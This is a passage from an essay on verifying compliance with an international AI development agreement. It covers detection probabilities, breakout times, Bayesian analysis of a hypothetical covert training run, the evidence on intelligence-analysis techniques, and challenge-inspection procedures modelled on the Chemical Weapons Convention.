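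The chance of detection can be lower than planned because inspectors may fail to recognize a falsified item they examine. If they recognized only 80% of dummy servers, the 37 checks would give about an 85% chance of detection instead of 90%. Negotiators would first have to settle the size of the violation. For training runs, they would have to answer Daley's questions about how large an undeclared run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly.

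### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, then at the RAND Corporation, argued in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?*, that the risk of discovery does not deter a violator by itself. To be deterred, the violator must also expect to lose more from the other side's reaction than it gains from cheating.

In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Other governments needed no intelligence to detect the violation. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed.

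In the incentive formula, *d* is therefore the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that governments then act, so better sensors add little to it if governments rarely act on what they find. If inspectors detect 90% of violations but governments punish only 30% of those, *d* is 27%. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase *d* only to about 30%, whereas doubling the share of detected violations that governments punish would increase it to 54%.

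Governments understandably hesitate to respond harshly, since doing so may damage trade or end an agreement that still does some good, and officials can use any remaining doubt as an excuse to wait. Daley's proposal for graduated consequences would help, because a government is more likely to carry out a modest penalty than a drastic one. If 90% of violations are detected, a penalty of 50 imposed after every detection averages 45 per violation, while a penalty of 100 imposed after only 30% of detections averages 27.

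The response also has to come before the violator has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore recommends monitoring training runs in progress and having a rapid procedure for challenging them. Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, and on which development steps to slow or pause if those signs appear. A short pause is easy to reverse, so a false alarm would do little harm and the parties could require little evidence before pausing.

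### How breakout and response times tip the balance

Officials who are considering an attack or another drastic step can often inspect first. Waiting is dangerous only if the violator may succeed before the inspectors report. Let *r* be the chance that it does. If the inspection would settle the question and costs little, acting immediately is better only if

*p > F / (F + r × M)*.

If an inspection takes three months and analysts have no idea how far a covert project has progressed, *r* is roughly three months divided by the breakout time. The table uses both ends of the previous section's range for a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, plus a much faster case.

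| Breakout time | *r* | Threshold if *M = F* | Threshold if *M = 10F* | Threshold if *M = 100F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 3% | 97% | 78% | 26% |
| 1.6 years | 16% | 86% | 39% | 6% |
| 3 months or less | 100% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Even if a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, officials who expect breakout to take nine years should inspect first unless they are at least 78% sure that a violation has occurred. If they expect it to take three months, they should act once they are 9% sure. Officials who agree on all the evidence and on how bad each error would be can therefore still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how fast algorithms improve.

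The speed of inspections matters as much as the breakout time. At Kumchang-ri, about nine months passed between the first public reports and the American visit. With a breakout time of 1.6 years and *M = 10F*, a delay that long lowers the threshold from 39% to 18%. If inspectors could enter within two weeks, the threshold would rise to 81%. A right to rapid inspection would protect honest parties from hasty action and give a cheat less time. It would help less if a visit could not settle the matter, for example if the suspected chips could be at any of a hundred sites.

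How well the response works can shift the balance just as much. If an attack would prevent only a tenth of the harm, which MIRI's doubts about sabotage suggest is possible, *M* falls from *10F* to *F*, and the threshold for a breakout time of 1.6 years rises from 39% to 86%.

When a rival could break out very quickly, acting on weak evidence may not help. If the rival needed two weeks to break out using its declared chips, and a government needed a month to decide and prepare, even a correct alarm would come too late to prevent the breakout. The argument for acting before an inspection is strongest when breakout takes longer than the response but less time than the inspection. If breakout is faster than the response, the parties need safeguards that already work on the day of the violation, such as Plan A's "continue" messages to chips.

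The essay on verification at gunpoint considers narrowing the uncertainty about breakout time by running a closely supervised "shadow" copy of the suspected project. International authorities would use only as many chips as they think a covert team could have and see how far they got. The essay leaves open whether this is a good idea. Officials would learn whether they could safely wait for an inspection, but the shadow project might produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

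## Reaching and stating a finding

Suppose two countries have signed a warning agreement like Daley's, under which they must declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors checking one country's chip accounts find 6,000 H100s missing from a cloud company's inventory. At 40% utilization, the chips could together finish a run of that size in about seven weeks. Analysts then notice that a former metalworks draws a steady 8 megawatts, about what 6,000 H100s would need. The country has declared no data center there. Finally, a foreign competitor reports that the cloud company is secretly training a large model.

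The analysts start with a 5% probability that the company is running a covert project. They then estimate how often each piece of evidence would appear with and without one. (All the figures in the case are invented.)

| Evidence | With a covert project | Without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortfall | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Odd power load | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Competitor's tip | 30% | 10% | 3 |

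Multiplying the ratios gives 36, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 36:19, a probability of about 65%. But the calculation treats the three items as independent. The correct ratio for each new item compares how probable it is with and without a covert project, given everything the analysts already know.

The analysts learn that the competitor had heard about the missing chips before it sent the tip. A competitor that knows of a shortfall might send such a tip about an honest company 20% of the time instead of 10%. That lowers the tip's ratio to 1.5 and the probability to 49%.

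The company may have moved chips to a new building and not yet updated its records, which would innocently explain both the shortfall and the power load. Suppose such moves cause one in eight shortfalls at honest companies, and that a move produces an odd power load 90% of the time, while other innocent shortfalls coincide with one 10% of the time. An honest company with a shortfall then has a 20% chance of also showing an odd load (1/8 × 90% + 7/8 × 10%). The ratio for the load falls from 4 to 2, and the probability of a covert project falls to 32%.

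The evidence has not changed, but under the earlier thresholds, which were based on invented figures, 65% would barely justify sanctions, while 32% would justify only an inspection.

### Choosing the next observation

Of 10,000 similar companies, 500 would have a covert project, and 36 of those would show all three pieces of evidence. Of the 9,500 honest companies, 76 would also show all three, about 43 because they had moved chips and 33 because a bookkeeping error coincided with an unrelated power load. A covert project therefore accounts for 36 of the 112 cases, or 32%, and an innocent chip move is slightly more likely, at 38%.

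The best next observation is one that these explanations predict differently. The table compares three options.

| Observation | Covert project | Innocent move | Error and unrelated load | Probability of a covert project if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cooling equipment in a new satellite image | 90% | 90% | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Shipping records that match the missing chips | 20% | 90% | 10% | 15% | 46% |
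| Traces of a large undeclared run, found on a visit | 80% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 9% |

A picture of cooling equipment would raise the probability only from 32% to 40%, because honestly moved chips need cooling too. Treating the picture as confirmation would be a mistake, and inspectors could make the same mistake if they found the 6,000 chips inside the building. To tell a covert project from an honest move, they would have to examine usage logs, stored copies of models and the cables between machines to find out how the chips had been used.

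The visit is the most informative of the three, but requesting the shipping records is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets. However, a request gives a guilty company warning and time to forge records or erase logs. Inspectors already inside the company could avoid that delay. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier AI companies and permission to read their communications and worklogs. The inspectors could look for messages about a move before anyone knew that it mattered. But a rival country's inspectors would also see almost everything else the company was doing.

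### When an inspection finds nothing

If a visit would uncover a covert project 80% of the time, a clean result should lower the probability that one exists from 32% to about 9%. The drop should be smaller if the host kept the inspectors waiting. A delay that let a cheating host remove half of the evidence might cut the detection rate to 40%, and the probability would then fall only to about 22%.

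Pieces of reassuring evidence can also depend on each other. If the company produces matching shipping records and inspectors find nothing on their visit, treating the two as independent lowers the probability to about 3%. But a company that can forge convincing records may also be good at cleaning out a building. If inspectors would catch such a company only half the time, the probability is about 8%.

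Governments do not always make this adjustment. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no banned weapons. Britain's Butler inquiry was surprised that officials did not re-evaluate their intelligence in early 2003 as the negative results accumulated, according to an account archived by Global Policy Forum. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former member of the nuclear inspection team says that Washington and London ignored much of what inspectors had learned in Iraq. Suppose an official had been 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and each visit had only a 20% chance of finding them if they existed. Twenty independent visits that found nothing would have lowered the probability to about 9%. The real visits were not fully independent, since faulty intelligence may have sent inspectors to the wrong places, but that possibility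 was also a reason to re-examine the intelligence.

### Testing the techniques

Heuer's advice to compare hypotheses side by side has become a formal procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts list the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, and favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the case of the missing chips, nothing contradicts either a covert project or an innocent move, so the two would tie, and ACH has no step for taking the 5% starting probability into account.

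Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just trained in ACH and had to use it. Their probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for analysts who chose their own approach and 33 for random answers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that ACH helped. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

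The analysts' notes suggest one reason. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took account of the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 not using it. The ACH group was better at recognizing which traits were informative, but its answers were no more accurate. Only five of that group followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training.

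The puzzle also left out coming up with hypotheses, which may be the part of ACH most useful for compliance. It supplied all four hypotheses and stipulated that the man was telling the truth, but real analysts have to think of the explanations themselves. An analyst who never considered an innocent move would have stopped at 49%. It therefore makes sense to keep ACH's list of hypotheses but replace its scoring with base rates and likelihood ratios.

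Simple corrections worked better in the experiment. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error for the whole sample from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Some of this gain was mechanical, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers did not do. Groups of three analysts achieved most of the reduction, so even a small inspectorate could use the method if its analysts wrote down their estimates separately.

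Teaching analysts to organize the numbers may help too. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts problems before and after a brief lesson. The lesson used diagrams that break a population into groups, much like the count of 10,000 companies above. Afterward, the analysts' answers were more consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule. The second test came immediately after the lesson, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

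Analysts should also state probabilities as numbers. In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates at the CIA, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now assign ranges to their terms: "unlikely" means 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55% and "likely" 55–80%. The three results for the missing chips (32%, 49% and 65%) would each get a different term. But 21% and 44% would both be "unlikely", although they might call for different responses. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of such rounding on more than 800,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Replacing the numbers with broad categories like these consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

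The evidence for structured dissent is more mixed. In small-group experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a member who sincerely disagreed prompted better thinking than one assigned to play devil's advocate. An inspectorate should look for analysts who actually doubt the main conclusion and ask them how probable they think it is and what observation would change their minds. Recording dissent is not enough if officials can ignore it. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a revived nuclear weapons program, but the war went ahead.

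Scored forecasting has stronger support. In a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour, and it improved their accuracy by roughly 10%. The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the cloud company is innocent, an analyst who put the chance of guilt at 65% scores 0.42, and one who put it at 32% scores 0.10.

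Analysts may never learn whether a country was cheating, but they can forecast events that inspectors will soon observe, such as whether a company will produce matching records within five days or a building will contain more than 1,000 chips. Ten inquiries a month, as estimated earlier, would provide about 120 such questions a year. Scoring the forecasts would also show whether analysts are too confident or too cautious. Mandel and colleagues cite a study of real intelligence forecasts in which analysts were too cautious, and making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the error.

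### Writing the finding

A finding should state separately what inspectors observed, what analysts infer from it and whether the agreement was broken. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the work this way in its article on suspected violations, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Inspectors report facts and describe how much access they had. The Executive Council, a body of member states, then considers whether any noncompliance has occurred.

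The analysts might write one assessment of the missing chips before the inspection and another afterward, if the records match and the inspectors find nothing wrong.

| | Before the inspection | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 6,000 H100s are missing from the accounts. An undeclared site draws a steady 8 MW. A competitor that knew of the shortfall alleges secret training. | The missing chips are at the site and match the shipping records. Inspectors had full access and found only service to customers. |
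| Inference | The probability of an undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP is about 32%. Reasonable assumptions give 14% to 56%. | The probability is now between 3% and 8%. |
| Innocent explanations | An unrecorded move (38%), or a bookkeeping error and an unrelated load (30%). | An unrecorded move, which the records support. |
| What would change the judgment | Shipping records, and usage logs from the site. | Signs that someone forged the records or erased logs. |
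| Legal conclusion | None yet. | The country reported the move late, which breaches the reporting rules. The evidence does not support a finding of an undeclared run. |

The range of 14% to 56% comes from varying the likelihood ratios: 2 to 4 for the shortfall, 1.5 to 3 for the power load and 1 to 2 for the tip. It doesn't include uncertainty about the starting probability of 5%, so the assessment should state that figure as well. A reader who prefers to start at 10% can then calculate that the same evidence leads to 50%.

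Separating the statements prevents two common misreadings. "The country broke the agreement" would be true after the inspection, but most people would take it to mean secret training. "Inspectors found no violation" would be false, and would make it harder to raise the issue if another report were late.

### From suspicion to accusation

A private question is usually the best first step, because an honest government can answer it without embarrassment and the questioner can drop the matter without appearing to retreat. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provide for such questions, followed if necessary by a short-notice inspection.

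| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 10 days | 5 days, with an acknowledgment within 36 hours |
| Approval of an inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it within 12 hours | Needs consensus in the Council |
| Speed | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
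| Yearly limit | None in the article | 20 in each country |

Under the faster timetable, inspectors could reach the metalworks about a week after the first question, well within the seven weeks the run would take. But the Council in that draft begins with only two members, the United States and China. If it needs consensus, either country can block an inspection on its own territory. The chemical convention avoids this by letting an inspection proceed unless members vote to stop it, and by barring both the accuser and the accused from voting. A council of two could not bar both, because nobody would be left to vote. It would need either neutral members or a right to inspect that requires no vote.

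An automatic right to an inspection can be abused, for example by a state that requests one to expose a rival's secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council stop frivolous requests and consider charging the accuser for some of the cost. The inspected state may also protect sensitive equipment unrelated to the convention and propose alternatives to full access.

No state has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, even when it suspected a serious violation. States have turned to improvised missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. After a chemical attack in Syria on April 7, 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) asks why the United States did not request an inspection instead. Basic arrangements for a rapid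 visit are also incomplete, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By May 2025, 51 states had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about the radio frequencies inspectors may use. The parties to an AI agreement that promises access within 24 hours would have to settle visas, flights and equipment in advance.

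If the answers to a question are unsatisfactory, a joint technical panel can examine the evidence before anyone makes an accusation. Under the chemical convention, the Council may ask a group of experts to study all the available data and submit a factual report. Scher and colleagues would allow closed technical sessions. A panel judging a specific case could work like the one Daley wants for sensitive tests, keeping its methods secret but publishing its conclusions and ranges of uncertainty. Daley adds that such a panel will not reassure anyone if the parties distrust it or the way it describes its results. Its members could help by estimating probabilities separately and publishing the range of their estimates, so that compromise wording would not hide a disagreement between American and Chinese experts.

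The response can then become stronger as the evidence does. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council can order more monitoring, require a party to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. A state may also take such action alone if it has "credible evidence" of a violation aimed at superintelligence. The draft makes force a last resort and requires a public justification, but it sets no minimum probability that a violation has occurred. One government could consider the evidence credible at a probability of 32% while another insisted on 90%. The parties could make such disagreements less likely by agreeing in advance on a minimum probability for each response.

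### Automatic triggers

States may avoid accusing a powerful country or one that a great power protects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose triggers that would start a challenge inspection automatically when monitoring detects an anomaly in computing activity. No government would have to make an accusation, and an honest country might find an inspection less insulting if it followed from a rule that applied to everyone.

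Nobody yet knows how often such triggers would go off at honest sites, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers still need to be calibrated. Suppose a country has 200 declared facilities, one of which is cheating, and a trigger has a 75% chance of detecting it in any month. The share of alarms that point to the cheating facility then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

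| False-alarm rate per facility per month | False alarms a year | Chance that a flagged facility is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 27% |
| 5% | 119 | 7% |
| 10% | 239 | 4% |

Even the lowest rate would exceed the 20 inspections a year allowed in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors might treat every visit as a formality, and could then miss the site that was cheating.

A trigger could instead automatically prompt a confidential question, and lead to an inspection only if a second, independent check also failed. If that check has the same error rates as a 5% trigger, false inspections fall from 119 a year to about six, but the chance of catching the cheat in a given month also falls, from 75% to 56%. If half of the innocent anomalies fail both checks for the same reason, such as an unrecorded move, about 60 false inspections a year would remain.

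The parties could measure these rates before any trigger took effect by holding a trial period without penalties, like the one suggested earlier for anomalies in general. But an operator who learned the exact trigger could keep a covert run just below it, so the parties would still need some random inspections.
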